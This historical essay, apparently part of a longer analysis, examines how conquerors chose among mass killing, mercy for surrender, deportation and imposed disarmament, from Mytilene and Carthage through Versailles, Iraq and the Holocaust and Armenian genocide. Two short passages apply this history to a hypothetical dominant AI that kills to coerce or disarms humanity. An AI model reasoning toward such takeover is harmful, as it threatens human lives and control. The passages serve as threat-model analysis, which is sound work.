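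Cleon, the most influential politician in Athens, wanted to keep the decree. He said that the subject cities obeyed only because Athens was strong, and that any of them might revolt if success brought freedom and failure brought nothing very terrible. He also thought the Mytileneans would always be enemies. He said that if they had won, they would have destroyed Athens, because people who attack without cause fear what a surviving victim may do.

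Diodotus answered that the assembly should decide what was useful to Athens, however guilty the Mytileneans were. He argued that the death penalty did not deter rebels, because they always expected to win, but that it did affect what they did once they were losing. A city that could hope for mercy would come to terms while it could still repay the cost of the war and go on paying tribute, whereas one that expected death would hold out to the end, leaving Athens to pay for a long siege and capture a ruin. He added that the common people in most cities favoured Athens over their own aristocrats, and that killing both would unite them.

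Cleon and Diodotus disagreed mainly about how many revolts the threat of death would prevent. Suppose that putting down a revolt costs Athens 100 talents of silver if the rebels can hope for mercy, and 300 if they can't, counting the longer siege and the lost revenue. Killing defeated rebels then saves money only if it prevents more than two-thirds of revolts.

Diodotus won by a few votes, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Athens still executed the men it considered the ringleaders, tore down the walls, took the ships and divided most of the island's land among Athenians, who rented it back to the Lesbians. The rents came to 90 talents a year, while Thucydides puts the whole empire's yearly tribute at the time at about 600.

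Eleven years later Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. In Thucydides' account of the talks in *The Peloponnesian War*, the Athenians say they would rather collect tribute from the Melians than destroy them. They refuse to let Melos stay neutral because their subjects would see that as weakness. When the Melians warn that attacking a neutral will make every other neutral an enemy, the Athenians answer that they worry much more about islanders and their own restless subjects. Melos refused to submit, hoping for help from Sparta. The help never came, and Melos surrendered after a siege. Athens killed the men, sold the women and children, and sent 500 settlers.

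The argument from reputation explains why Athens would not leave Melos alone. It may not explain the killing, because Thucydides records no debate about what to do with the Melians after they surrendered. He was in exile by then and could not have heard the conference. He admits that he wrote speeches partly to fit what he thought the occasion required, so both debates are better evidence of how Greeks of his time reasoned than of what anyone said.

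Later events support Diodotus's argument. Many subject cities, including Mytilene, revolted in 412 BC, although Athens had by then killed the men of Scione, another rebel city, and of Melos. They revolted because Athens had just lost a huge fleet in Sicily and looked likely to lose the war. Nobody can tell how many would have revolted earlier without the killings.

### Mercy for those who submit early

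Cleon's rule would have killed rebels whether they surrendered or not. A more effective threat spares people who surrender quickly and kills those who hold out. The historian Bret Devereaux writes in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023* that in early modern Europe, a besieged city that accepted terms could expect lenient treatment, while one that the army had to storm could expect pillage and massacre. He attributes this mostly to expediency, since the first soldiers into a defended breach were almost sure to suffer terrible losses.

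The Assyrian empire, centred on what is now northern Iraq, used both destruction and removal. Jewish Virtual Library's *Exile, Assyrian* credits King Tiglath-Pileser III, in the eighth century BC, with making deportation a general policy against rebellion. He also moved other conquered peoples into the places he had emptied. The policy kept most of the population alive and working, but separated people from the land and neighbours that a revolt would have depended on. Radner (2018), in *Lost tribes of Israel*, describes resettlement as a mass effort meant to affect every land under Assyrian rule, and calls "deportation" a loaded term for it.

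Assyrian officials could present deportation as a reason to surrender. In the Bible's account of the campaign against Judah in 701 BC, an Assyrian envoy promises the people of Jerusalem that if they surrender, they will eat from their own vines until the king moves them to a land as good as theirs. The Assyrians had already taken Lachish, Judah's second city, and later carved scenes of its fall on the walls of a palace at Nineveh. King Hezekiah paid a heavy tribute and kept Jerusalem and his throne.

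The Mongols made the choice between submission and destruction more explicit. They expected a ruler who submitted to come in person, send relatives as hostages, supply troops and pay taxes. The ruler of the Uighurs did so in 1209 and kept his throne, and Uighur scribes later helped run the empire. In 1221 the city of Herat, in what is now Afghanistan, surrendered, and the Mongols spared most of its people. It then rebelled, and the Mongols destroyed it in 1222.

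The Mongols' promise to spare those who submitted worked only if people believed it, and the Mongols did not always keep it. The Persian historian Juvayni, who worked for them, says that the governor of Merv surrendered the city in 1221 and that they killed nearly everyone anyway, sparing some craftsmen and children. Such a massacre might frighten the next city into surrendering or convince it that surrender was useless. Most of the region's cities fell within about two years, so fear probably helped the Mongols more than distrust hurt them, though their armies were also very hard to beat.

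### Carthage gives up its weapons

Carthage, on the coast of what is now Tunisia, lost its second great war with Rome in 201 BC. Rome let it keep its city but took its elephants and nearly all its warships, made it pay an indemnity over fifty years, and forbade it to wage war abroad without permission. This left Carthage exposed to Massinissa, king of neighbouring Numidia and a Roman ally, who kept taking its land. Roman envoys sent to settle the disputes usually sided with him. In the winter of 151–150 BC Carthage fought him without permission and lost most of an army of 58,000.

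Appian, writing in *The Punic Wars* some three centuries after the events, says that the Senate had already decided on war and was looking for an excuse. In 149 BC it sent the consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, to Africa with more than 80,000 men and secret orders to continue the war until they had razed Carthage. Meanwhile Rome promised the Carthaginians their freedom and their own laws if they sent 300 sons of leading families as hostages and obeyed the consuls' further orders. Polybius, a Greek historian who knew the Roman commander Scipio Aemilianus, reports that Carthage sent the hostages even though people there noticed with alarm that the promise did not mention the city itself.

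The consuls then demanded all the city's weapons. By Appian's count, they received 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. Once the city was disarmed, the consul Censorinus announced that Rome would demolish Carthage and that its people must move at least 15 kilometres from the sea. Banno, one of the Carthaginian envoys, asked what Rome could fear from a city without ships, weapons or elephants. In Appian's version, Censorinus replied that the sight of the sea and the empty docks and barracks would always tempt Carthaginians to win back what they had lost. He wanted to remove these reminders as well as their ability to recover.

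Censorinus told the envoys that Rome considered the people to be Carthage, "not the ground and buildings where you live". Rome was offering them their lives, their laws and the choice of a new site. But the envoy Banno said a population that lived by the sea could not survive inland, and the historian Serge Lancel thinks the loss of its temples and cemeteries would have killed the community more surely than the move itself.

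The Carthaginians refused. They turned their temples into workshops and, according to Appian, made 100 shields and 300 swords a day. At that rate, replacing the shields of 200,000 men would have taken more than five years. Even so, the city held out for three years. In 146 BC Scipio Aemilianus captured and destroyed it, and the Romans enslaved the survivors. Rome had obtained the weapons by deception, without a battle, but its last demand gave a disarmed people a reason to fight to the end, as Diodotus would have predicted. The episode is also an extreme case of the commitment problem, because the Romans had decided to break their promise before they made it.

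### Whether Rome acted out of fear

People disagreed from the start about why Rome destroyed Carthage. Polybius records that some Greeks praised Rome for removing a constant threat to its empire. Others thought the Romans had acquired a lust for domination, since Carthage had done them no immediate harm and had obeyed all their orders.

Vogel-Weidemann (1989), in *Carthago Delenda Est*, reviews modern explanations for why Rome destroyed Carthage. She finds little support for the theory that Rome wanted Carthage's trade, because the ancient sources don't mention it and Rome did not take over the port. She also rejects the theory that Rome destroyed the city to keep it from Massinissa, who had been a loyal ally for half a century. She takes more seriously the explanation that Rome feared Carthage. Excavations show that Carthage was richer between 200 and 146 BC than ever before, with large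 new harbour works and remains of ship sheds. Carthage's obligations to pay an indemnity and hand over hostages, which had given Rome some control over its affairs, were also ending by 151 BC. The senator Cato, who had lived through the previous war with Carthage and pressed hardest for a new one, argued that anyone preparing to attack him at a time of their own choosing was already his enemy.

The ship sheds don't establish that Carthage was preparing for war before Rome's final ultimatum. The ancient geographer Strabo says that the preparations began afterwards, and the historian F. Limonier points out that the ships could date from then. The historian W. V. Harris doubts that Carthage deeply frightened anyone in Rome in the 150s, and attributes the war largely to a hunger for power. Kiernan (2004), in *The First Genocide*, emphasises Cato's ideology, including his prejudice against foreign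 cultures and idealised view of farming, and compares it with the ideologies of twentieth-century killers.

Vogel-Weidemann concludes that Rome destroyed Carthage partly from well-founded fear and partly from a colder policy of destroying centres of resistance as a warning. That seems about right, though fear explains why Rome wanted to keep Carthage weak much better than why it demolished the city after it had disarmed. Rome could have put a garrison there, as Sparta did in Athens after defeating it in 404 BC. The consul Censorinus might have answered that Athens threw the garrison out within about a year and was rebuilding its walls within ten. But Rome also destroyed the Greek city of Corinth in 146 BC, and Corinth had never threatened its survival. *A Tale of Three Cities* (2023), a chapter in *The Cambridge World History of Genocide*, interprets both acts as conspicuous destruction meant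 to deter others. It treats Carthage as different because some Romans, worried about Rome's survival, had decided to destroy it before they had a pretext.

### How far to trust the numbers

Strabo wrote that Carthage had 700,000 inhabitants just before the war. The historian B. H. Warmington thinks this impossible and suggests about 200,000. The historian Yann Le Bohec estimates that more than 55,000 people survived the city's capture. The war could have killed well over 100,000 people or several times as many, depending on the city's starting population and how many country people took refuge inside the walls.

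The numbers for other cases are also unreliable. The Assyrian king Sennacherib claimed to have taken 200,150 people from Judah in 701 BC, which many scholars consider far too many for so small a kingdom. The historian Bustenay Oded estimated from royal inscriptions that the Assyrians deported about 4.5 million people over three centuries, and Radner acknowledges that people may hesitate to take such inscriptions at face value. Juvayni reports a count of 1.3 million dead at Merv, which was probably several times the city's normal population. The manuscripts put the number of ringleaders executed after the revolt of Mytilene at just over 1,000, but this may be a copyist's mistake for a much smaller number.

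Rulers who wanted other cities to surrender and chroniclers on the losing side both had reasons to exaggerate how many people had been killed or carried off. Their figures are therefore better evidence that rulers used terror as a policy than of how many people died. Some of the best-known cases were also small. Melos, for example, had far too few people to meet Valentino's threshold for a mass killing.

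### Why victors usually wanted survivors

In most of these cases the victor destroyed one city to rule others. According to Appian, after the fall of Carthage the Romans destroyed the towns that had stood by it, gave land to the towns that had helped Rome, taxed everyone else and sent a governor every year. World History Encyclopedia's *Genocide in the Ancient World* says that victors quite often killed everyone in a city that had refused to surrender. A victor who wanted subjects could still do this, because each such killing gave the next city a reason to surrender.

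Babylon is one of the exceptions. After it rebelled repeatedly against Assyria, Sennacherib gave up on ruling it and destroyed the city in 689 BC. His son Esarhaddon rebuilt it. Babylon fought Assyria again from 652 to 648 BC and revolted once more in 626. In 612 the Babylonians and their allies destroyed Nineveh, the Assyrian capital. Neither destroying nor rebuilding Babylon made Assyria safe, and Babylonians living outside the city had survived its destruction and could still rebel.

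Other victors wanted land more than subjects. Devereaux says that in the oldest kind of warfare, civilians were often the main target because the attackers wanted to force a neighbouring group to move away. Athens likewise replaced the population of Melos with its own settlers. Victors preferred subjects when they could tax and govern them profitably.

An AI that killed some people to frighten the rest into obedience would be acting like the Mongols or the Romans, and it would need to leave most people alive for the threat to be useful. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to set an example, but it might still worry, as Censorinus did, that a disarmed people could recover.

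## How long imposed disarmament lasted, from Versailles to 1945

A victor can safely spare a disarmed enemy only while the limits on its weapons and forces hold, so it matters how long such limits have lasted and why they ended.

Napoleon's limits on the Prussian army held for less than five years. He had defeated and occupied Prussia in 1806. In September 1808 France agreed to withdraw its troops in return for 140 million francs and a ceiling of 42,000 men on the Prussian army, a figure Napoleon himself insisted on, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty of Paris (1808)*. Prussia got around the ceiling by rotating men through the army. Each company released three to five men a month and trained recruits to replace them, which produced up to 60 extra trained men per company each year. Fandom's *Royal Prussian Army of the Napoleonic Wars* puts the resulting reserve at 30,000 to 150,000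 men, a range too wide to show how much the rotation mattered. Napoleon's own losses probably mattered more. After he lost most of his army in Russia in 1812, he could no longer punish Prussia, which joined the war against him early the next year. By 1815, according to *Prussian Army of the Napoleonic Wars*, Prussia had about 358,000 soldiers.

### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The First World War ended before the Allies had destroyed the German army or occupied most of Germany, and doing so would have meant heavy Allied losses. Tanner (1992) explains in *From Versailles to Baghdad* that arms limits appeal to victors in this position because the limits can replace further fighting.

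Under the Versailles Treaty of 1919, Germany could keep an army of 100,000 men and a small navy. It had to abolish conscription and the General Staff that had planned its wars, and it could have no air force, submarines, tanks or poison gas. It had to keep its troops and fortifications out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium, and out of a strip 50 kilometres wide east of the Rhine. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not build a reserve by training men briefly and replacing them, as Prussia had. Marshal Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, had also wanted to control military spending, but the Allies left that out, and Germany invested heavily in weapons research.

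The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission supervised Germany's disarmament with about 400 officers, who could go anywhere in the country as often as they wished, at Germany's expense. Tanner counts more than 33,000 inspections between 1919 and 1927. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

The Allied inspectors in Germany started too late to learn how many weapons there had been. The Treaty of Versailles took effect only in January 1920, fourteen months after the fighting stopped, and by then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) describes German liaison officers who failed to turn up for inspections, or who warned the inspectors that crowds would attack them. In 1922, crowds stoned Allied cars in two towns. The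 inspection commission resorted to paying informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of whatever they helped it find. At a factory in Wittenau it found 113,000 unfinished rifle barrels, its most important discovery of war material according to a 1925 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, spread the work of the banned General Staff among other offices and trained his 100,000 men as the core of a larger force. The army also trained short-term recruits and worked with nationalist veterans' associations. It did some of its riskiest work in the Soviet Union, where the two countries' armies cooperated on tanks at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and pilot training at Lipetsk. The Soviet Union wanted German technical knowledge, and Germany wanted somewhere to test banned weapons. The German navy subsidised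 a firm in The Hague that kept up with submarine design.

These violations added less to Germany's strength than their number suggests. In February 1927 Seeckt's successor, General Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet that the army controlled about 350,000 illegal rifles, roughly one for every seventeen that Germany had destroyed. He thought the army had only enough ammunition for one day of battle. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. Britain, France and Poland each had more than 250,000 soldiers.

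### What the Allies knew and what they did

The Allies knew about most of this. Burns and Urquidi conclude from research in captured German documents that the commission missed no important violation, though they note that people who break treaties may not put it in writing. Attachés and other intelligence sources did about as well after the inspectors left. In 1930 a British General Staff survey listed eight kinds of violation, including illegal reserves and training with gas. About a year later the British attaché in Berlin noticed that the army's dummy anti-tank guns had wooden barrels but real steel carriages and sights. He reckoned that if the army had a secret stock of real barrels, it could turn the dummies into working guns within hours.

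The Allies were much less consistent about enforcement. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and by the autumn Germany had met most of the terms. France and Belgium did occupy it in January 1923, but to punish Germany for unpaid war reparations. The German government stopped cooperating with the inspectors, and almost no inspections took place for nearly two years. Burns and Urquidi date Germany's systematic evasion of the treaty from this occupation. The threat had worked, but occupying the Ruhr over a different dispute gave Germans a stronger reason to rearm.

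A general inspection in 1924 and 1925 found that Germany was complying with the terms in about 95 percent of cases. The French saw the remaining violations as a danger to their security, while the British wanted to end the inspections. Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925, and the Allies left the northern Rhineland even though some violations were unresolved. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported the secret work in the Soviet Union. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission anyway, and it left on 31 January 1927.

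The Allied control commission's final report went to the League of Nations in July 1927. More than six years later, Anthony Eden, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the report was still in the League's archives (Hansard, 1933). Newspapers printed parts of it that same week. According to *Germany's Obligations* (Papers Past), the commission had concluded that the ultimate purpose of the German army's training was to prepare for war.

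By then Hitler was in power, and France had compiled a dossier on German rearmament. In August 1933 it asked Britain to check the evidence. The War Office agreed with about 90 percent of it, but the Foreign Office would not say so to the French. Many in Britain thought the Versailles terms unjust, and the government hoped for a general disarmament treaty to replace them. The Foreign Secretary also said Britain's information came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the case to the League would mean a direct conflict between the two countries, and France apparently dropped it.

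The Foreign Secretary's excuse was partly valid. Governments could learn about German arms without inspectors, but they had lost the only body that could officially and publicly establish a violation.

Hitler still feared a French response. He decided in late 1933 to triple the army, but he concealed the expansion until Germany had recovered the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, on 1 March 1935. Within days he announced that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March he brought back conscription. In June Britain agreed to a larger German navy. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland. France had the stronger army, but French estimates often counted Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers, and French leaders did not realise how large their advantage was.

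### Whether the Versailles limits failed

Some historians regard Germany's disarmament after World War I as a failure because the country went to war again in 1939. But Richard Shuster argues in *German Disarmament After World War I* (Routledge, 2006) that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten Europe. Burns and Urquidi agree about the 1920s, and cite the historian Berenice Carroll's finding that rearmament did not speed up significantly after the inspectors left.

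Tanner is more critical. He thinks giving foreign officers the right to search anything humiliated Germans so deeply that the political damage outweighed the gain in security. The treaty also left Germany open to armed pressure from its neighbours, and German leaders saw illegal rearmament as the only answer. Even so, he blames the coercion less than the other powers' failure to disarm. The Allies had described Germany's disarmament as the first step towards everyone's, so their failure gave Hitler a respectable argument when he repudiated the treaty.

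The effect of the humiliation is hard to measure, because defeat, inflation and unemployment also embittered Germans. The military result is clearer, since Germany was too weak to attack its main enemies for about fifteen years. It regained its strength after Britain and France saw it rearming and decided not to stop it.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

Churchill recalled that at Tehran in 1943 Stalin proposed shooting 50,000 German officers and technicians to end Germany's military power, then said he was joking. In 1945 the Allies instead occupied all of Germany, dissolved its armed forces and took over its government. In Japan the American-led occupation disbanded the army and navy. The 1947 constitution, which American officials drafted, renounced war and the keeping of armed forces.

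Strictly speaking, this disarmament was shorter than the one after Versailles. The Korean War, which began in 1950, persuaded the United States that it needed its former enemies against the Soviet Union. Japan formed a police reserve that year, on American orders, and turned it into the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and began to build an army. This time the victors wanted the rearmament and helped set its terms. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also accepted controls under an alliance of Western European states, which Tanner notes ended only in 1986. Japan's peace treaty contained no arms limits, since its constitution already did. American troops stayed in both countries.

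Neither Germany nor Japan has threatened its former enemies since 1945, which is what the victors wanted from disarmament. Nobody can say exactly why, because so much changed at once. Both had lost so completely that few people could claim, as German nationalists did after 1918, that the army had never been beaten. Both recovered economically under new governments, and both feared the Soviet Union. An American guarantee also let West Germany and Japan obey the limits and still be fairly safe. Carthage after 201 BC and Germany after 1919 had few weapons and no reliable ally against armed neighbours, so obeying left them exposed.

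The treaties that the Allies made with Germany's smaller partners in 1947 suggest that how long arms limits lasted depended heavily on the nearest great power. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria blatantly broke their limits because the Soviet Union, which controlled them, was preparing for war with Yugoslavia. Finland, which also bordered the Soviet Union but kept its own government, did not free itself from its limits until 1990, although it bought some banned aircraft and missiles by reinterpreting the text.

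### Iraq after 1991

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 did not occupy Iraq. The UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors took charge of the destruction, which the Allies at Versailles had left to the German government under their supervision. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors left in 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

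By then the policy had largely worked. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons on behalf of the American government after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. But Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons in secret and kept poor records, and it had lied so often that other governments didn't believe its denials. The United States and Britain gave these weapons as their main reason for invading. Iraq had mostly disarmed, but its enemies could not be sure of that and attacked, whereas Hitler's enemies had held back even though they knew Germany had rearmed.

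### Enforcement and acceptance

Tanner remarks that formal arms limits on defeated states have been surprisingly rare, so any general conclusion depends on a handful of cases. Inspection was the easiest condition to meet in those cases. In Germany, a few hundred officers found nearly everything that mattered. Inspection is still necessary, because a victor who cannot tell whether an enemy has disarmed may attack one that has, as happened in Iraq.

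Keeping up the will to enforce was much harder. Troops on the spot helped, because Germany could not remove a garrison without committing an act of war. The last Allied soldiers left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. When Germany sent troops back in 1936, France would have had to invade to reverse a move that a garrison might have prevented. The Versailles powers disagreed within months of the treaty taking effect and had lost interest in enforcing it within about seven years. A dominant AI that disarmed humanity might not lose interest in this way, and it would have no allies to quarrel with unless there were several such AIs.

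Victors needed little enforcement once the defeated came to accept the settlement. West Germany and Japan were occupied for years, but in return they got self-government, trade and protection. Prussia got only the withdrawal of French troops, and Germany after Versailles got little beyond a seat in the League in 1926. A victor who offers the defeated nothing has to guard them indefinitely, and rulers who found that burden too heavy have sometimes turned to more permanent measures, including mass killing.

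## How expulsion and confinement turned into extermination

Valentino's claim that leaders turn to mass killing only after milder measures have failed depends heavily on Nazi Germany. The regime spent years trying to get rid of the Jews in other ways before it set out to murder all of them. The claim fits other cases less well. The Ottoman government killed Armenians by deporting them, and other governments have expelled whole populations without going on to exterminate them.

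### Emigration, Lublin and Madagascar

Hitler wrote in 1919 that Germany should take away the Jews' legal rights and then aim at "the removal of the Jews altogether". In the 1930s his regime pursued that removal mostly by driving Jews to emigrate. More than half of Germany's roughly 500,000 Jews had left by the time war began in September 1939, even though the regime robbed them as they left and most countries were reluctant to take penniless refugees. The war then cut off most routes out. According to Browning's *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), the conquest of Poland also brought nearly two million more Jews under German control, far more than had emigrated.

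Browning (2023), in *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution*, describes how Himmler planned that autumn to expel 7.5 million Poles and 500,000 Jews from the parts of western Poland that Germany had annexed, and to put the Jews in a reservation near Lublin. In October Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer who organised deportations, sent a few thousand Jews to Nisko, a town on the edge of the region, but his superiors stopped him within weeks. The wider deportations caused chaos. Hans Frank, who had to receive the deportees in central Poland, opposed them, and Hermann Göring, who ran the war economy, argued that experiments on this scale had to wait until Germany won the war. By the spring of 1940 the two men had almost stopped the deportations.

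In May 1940, with France close to defeat, Himmler suggested sending the Jews overseas, perhaps to an African colony. In the same memorandum he rejected the physical extermination of a people as "un-German and impossible". Hitler told him the memorandum was "very good and correct". A junior official in the Foreign Office separately proposed Madagascar, then a French colony, and by 18 June Hitler was describing the idea to Mussolini. But Germany could not ship millions of people there without open sea routes and British merchant ships, so the plan depended on defeating Britain. Planning stopped after Germany lost the Battle of Britain.

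Neither plan was a humane alternative to killing. One attraction of the Lublin region was that its marshes could cause "a severe decimation of the Jews". Browning calls the policy of these years one of expulsion and decimation, but he warns against treating the genocide as the only possible outcome. In January 1939 Hitler had threatened that another world war would bring the "destruction of the Jewish race in Europe". Browning thinks that if Germany had shipped the Jews to Madagascar, historians would now say that this was what Hitler had meant.

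While German officials looked for somewhere to send Poland's Jews, they shut them in ghettos with too little food. Tens of thousands died of hunger and disease in Warsaw alone. In July 1941 Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in western Poland, wrote to Eichmann that there might not be enough food for all the Jews that winter. He used this shortage, which Germany had caused, to argue for killing those who could not work, suggesting that it might be kinder than letting them starve.

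### Murder in the Soviet Union and the end of expulsion

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its planners already expected "umpteen million people" there to starve, and Himmler's staff were working on a settlement plan that assumed the local population would shrink by 30 to 40 million. At first, the SS squads that followed the army shot mainly Jewish men of military age and Jews in leading positions. On 16 July Hitler told his ministers that the best way to pacify the territory was "shooting anyone who even looks askance at us". Himmler sent in nearly 19,000 more men, and during August they and the original squads began killing large numbers of women and children. By mid-September this was the policy everywhere in the occupied Soviet territories.

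Germany never tried to expel the Soviet Jews before it began killing them, so failed removal can't directly explain their murder. But killing the men created a preventive argument for killing their children. In October 1943 Himmler told Nazi party leaders that he had not felt entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge. He was justifying the policy two years later, so this may not have been his reason at the time.

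Hitler took longer to decide about the rest of Europe's Jews. In August 1941 he refused to deport the Jews of Germany until the eastern campaign was over. On 2 September Höppner complained that he couldn't plan the deportations without knowing whether the regime meant the deportees to live or wanted them "totally eradicated". Two weeks later Hitler changed his mind and ordered the Jews of Germany deported to Lodz, in annexed Poland, before being sent further east in the spring. The first train left on 15 October.

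Spain then offered to move about 2,000 Jews with Spanish citizenship from France to Spanish Morocco. The German Foreign Office wanted to accept, because this would mean fewer Jews in Europe. On 17 October the office of Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, refused, saying that Jews in Morocco would be "too much out of the direct reach" of the measures planned for after the war. On 23 October the regime banned Jewish emigration altogether.

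The refusal is strong evidence that the genocide was not a last resort. The offer covered only 2,000 people, and nobody was offering to take millions. But a regime that still wanted to remove the Jews would have accepted it, and this one preferred to keep them within reach. Officials went on settling the details, including at the Wannsee conference in January 1942. According to *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution*, even minor Foreign Office officials knew by 10 February that the Madagascar Plan was defunct.

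### The dispute over when Hitler decided

Browning (2003), in *Initiating the Final Solution*, says most historians agree that there was no single decision, that the killing squads had no clear order before the invasion to murder every Soviet Jew, and that leaders were still making vital decisions in 1942. Historians disagree about when and why the plan grew to include all the Jews of Europe.

| Historian | Turning point | Explanation |
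|---|---|---|
| Richard Breitman | Early 1941 | Hitler decided while preparing to invade the Soviet Union, and later decisions put this into effect |
| Philippe Burrin | Autumn 1941 | Hitler had resolved in the mid-1930s to settle accounts with the Jews if he had to fight on all fronts, and now he did |
| Christopher Browning | September–October 1941 | Hitler, elated by victories, gave up expulsion for total murder |
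| Christian Gerlach | December 1941 | The failed invasion blocked expulsion to the east, and American entry into the war ended the Jews' value as hostages |
| Peter Longerich | April–May 1942 | A policy of annihilation that began in September 1939 took its final form |

Arno Mayer, another historian who stresses the Soviet war, thinks that the Nazis turned to genocide out of rage when the invasion stalled.

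Gerlach's account best supports the idea that extermination was a last resort, because in it Hitler decided only once he had nowhere left to send the Jews. In Browning's account, by contrast, Hitler chose extermination just when he expected to control more land than ever. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote on 4 October that Hitler thought the Soviet army would be "demolished in fourteen days" if the weather held.

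Few documents survive from the top of the regime, and Hitler seldom gave written orders, so each of these dates is partly inference. Browning relies in places on Eichmann's post-war testimony, which other historians distrust. The emigration ban fits his date well, though Gerlach could answer that a regime holding hostages would also forbid them to leave. Heydrich's reference to measures planned for after the war makes that reading less likely. Browning's date seems more convincing, but the earlier failures still matter. By autumn 1941 the regime had spent two years planning removals that did not work, and its officials had become used to the idea that most deportees would die.

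Browning and the historians he disagrees with accept that, long before 1941, Hitler wanted to be rid of the Jews. Because he saw any solution short of that as a failure, he was already dangerous while his officials were still studying how to deport them by ship.

### The Armenian deportations

About two million Armenians lived in the Ottoman Empire in 1915. The historian Ronald Grigor Suny thinks the government acted out of panic (*Armenian Genocide*, 1914-1918-online). Early that year it had lost more than 45,000 men in a failed offensive against Russia, and the Allies were attacking Gallipoli in the west. Some Armenians had deserted or fled to the Russian side, and Armenians from Russia were fighting in the Russian army. Most Ottoman Armenians supported the empire, and many fought for it, but its leaders came to believe that all Armenians were an internal enemy.

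The government disarmed its Armenian soldiers and had them killed, then deported Armenian civilians to the Syrian desert, claiming it needed to secure the area behind the front. Irregular fighters organised by the ruling party massacred many on the way, and many of those who arrived starved. Suny considers the estimate of 600,000 to 800,000 dead the most accurate, while other estimates go as high as 1.5 million.

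Syria was part of the empire, so the deportations did not remove the Armenians from Ottoman rule. The government also let its own irregulars attack the convoys, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only wanted to move the Armenians away from the front. Suny says the government aimed to reduce their numbers, scatter the survivors and settle Muslim refugees from the Balkans in their place. It also forced hundreds of thousands of women and children to convert to Islam, and most of the converts survived in Muslim families. The Nazis defined Jews by ancestry, so they did not spare Jews who converted.

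Stanton therefore seems right to object to Valentino that this deportation was a way of killing, not an alternative to it. Scholars still disagree about when the leaders decided to kill. Vahakn Dadrian traced the plan to party meetings in 1910 and 1911 and saw the war mainly as a pretext. Suny finds no prewar plan and says the genocide would not have happened without the war. Donald Bloxham thinks regional measures grew more radical until, by early summer 1915, they had become a policy of killing throughout the empire.

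In *When Was the Decision to Annihilate the Armenians Taken?*, Akçam (2019) argues that the decision was made between 15 February and 3 March 1915. His main evidence is a letter of 3 March in which Bahaettin Şakir, head of the party's paramilitary organisation, wrote that the party's central committee had decided to exterminate the Armenians. Earlier researchers did not think the letter was authentic. Clark University, where Akçam teaches, reports that he matched its signature to Şakir's on other documents. He admits that nobody can settle the question conclusively with the documents now available. If he is right, the decision to kill came more than three months before the general deportation order, which a chronology from UQTR, a university in Quebec, dates to 21 June.

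Akçam also finds an escalation, but one that began with selective killing. In December 1914 the paramilitaries' branch in Erzurum, in the east, decided to kill particular groups of Armenians whom it regarded as likely rebel leaders or attackers. Provincial governors then pressed Istanbul for an empire-wide decision to destroy the Armenians as a people. In his account, failed expulsion played no part in this escalation.

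The war was only one of the Ottoman leaders' reasons for acting against the Armenians. In February 1914 the government had accepted reforms in the Armenian provinces under European pressure, and it feared that Russia would use them to interfere. In a note of May 1915 the interior minister, Talat Pasha, wrote that the government had been working on a complete solution to this problem before the war interrupted that work. He now wanted to make the temporary wartime measures permanent.

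### The Greek–Turkish exchange of 1923

In January 1923, after Turkey had defeated a Greek army in Anatolia, the two governments agreed to exchange their minorities by force. *The Compulsory Exchange of Populations* (Petropulos, 1976) reports how many people were exchanged.

| | Already gone by January 1923 | Still to move |
|---|---|---|
| Greek Orthodox from Turkey | about 848,000 | about 200,000 |
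| Muslims from Greece | about 115,000 | about 388,000 |

The agreement forbade people to return without permission and gave their property to the state they left. Greeks in Istanbul and Muslims in Western Thrace, about 100,000 of each, could stay.

The agreement is an example of expulsion without extermination only with heavy qualification. Klapsis (2014), in *Violent Uprooting and Forced Migration*, says that on the Greek side it did little more than legalise a flight that had already happened. openDemocracy's *A century of genocide, 1915-2009* counts Greeks and other Christians among the victims of Ottoman and Turkish genocide. The agreement came after much of the violence, so it cannot show that removal prevented that violence, but it did give the last 200,000 Greeks in Anatolia a way out that the Armenians had lacked.

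They had it because a Greek state was willing to take them. Its negotiator, Eleutherios Venizelos, had proposed the exchange in October 1922, saying he needed the departing Muslims' homes for refugees who had already arrived. Petropulos doubts that this was the whole reason, since Greece would also have to take in another 200,000 people, and much of the Muslims' land already had Greek tenants. He suggests that Venizelos wanted to convince Turkey and the great powers that Greece had given up its claims to Turkish territory, and that moving out the Greeks who lived there was the most convincing way to do so. Petropulos offers this only as a hypothesis, because Venizelos would have had good reason to hide that motive.

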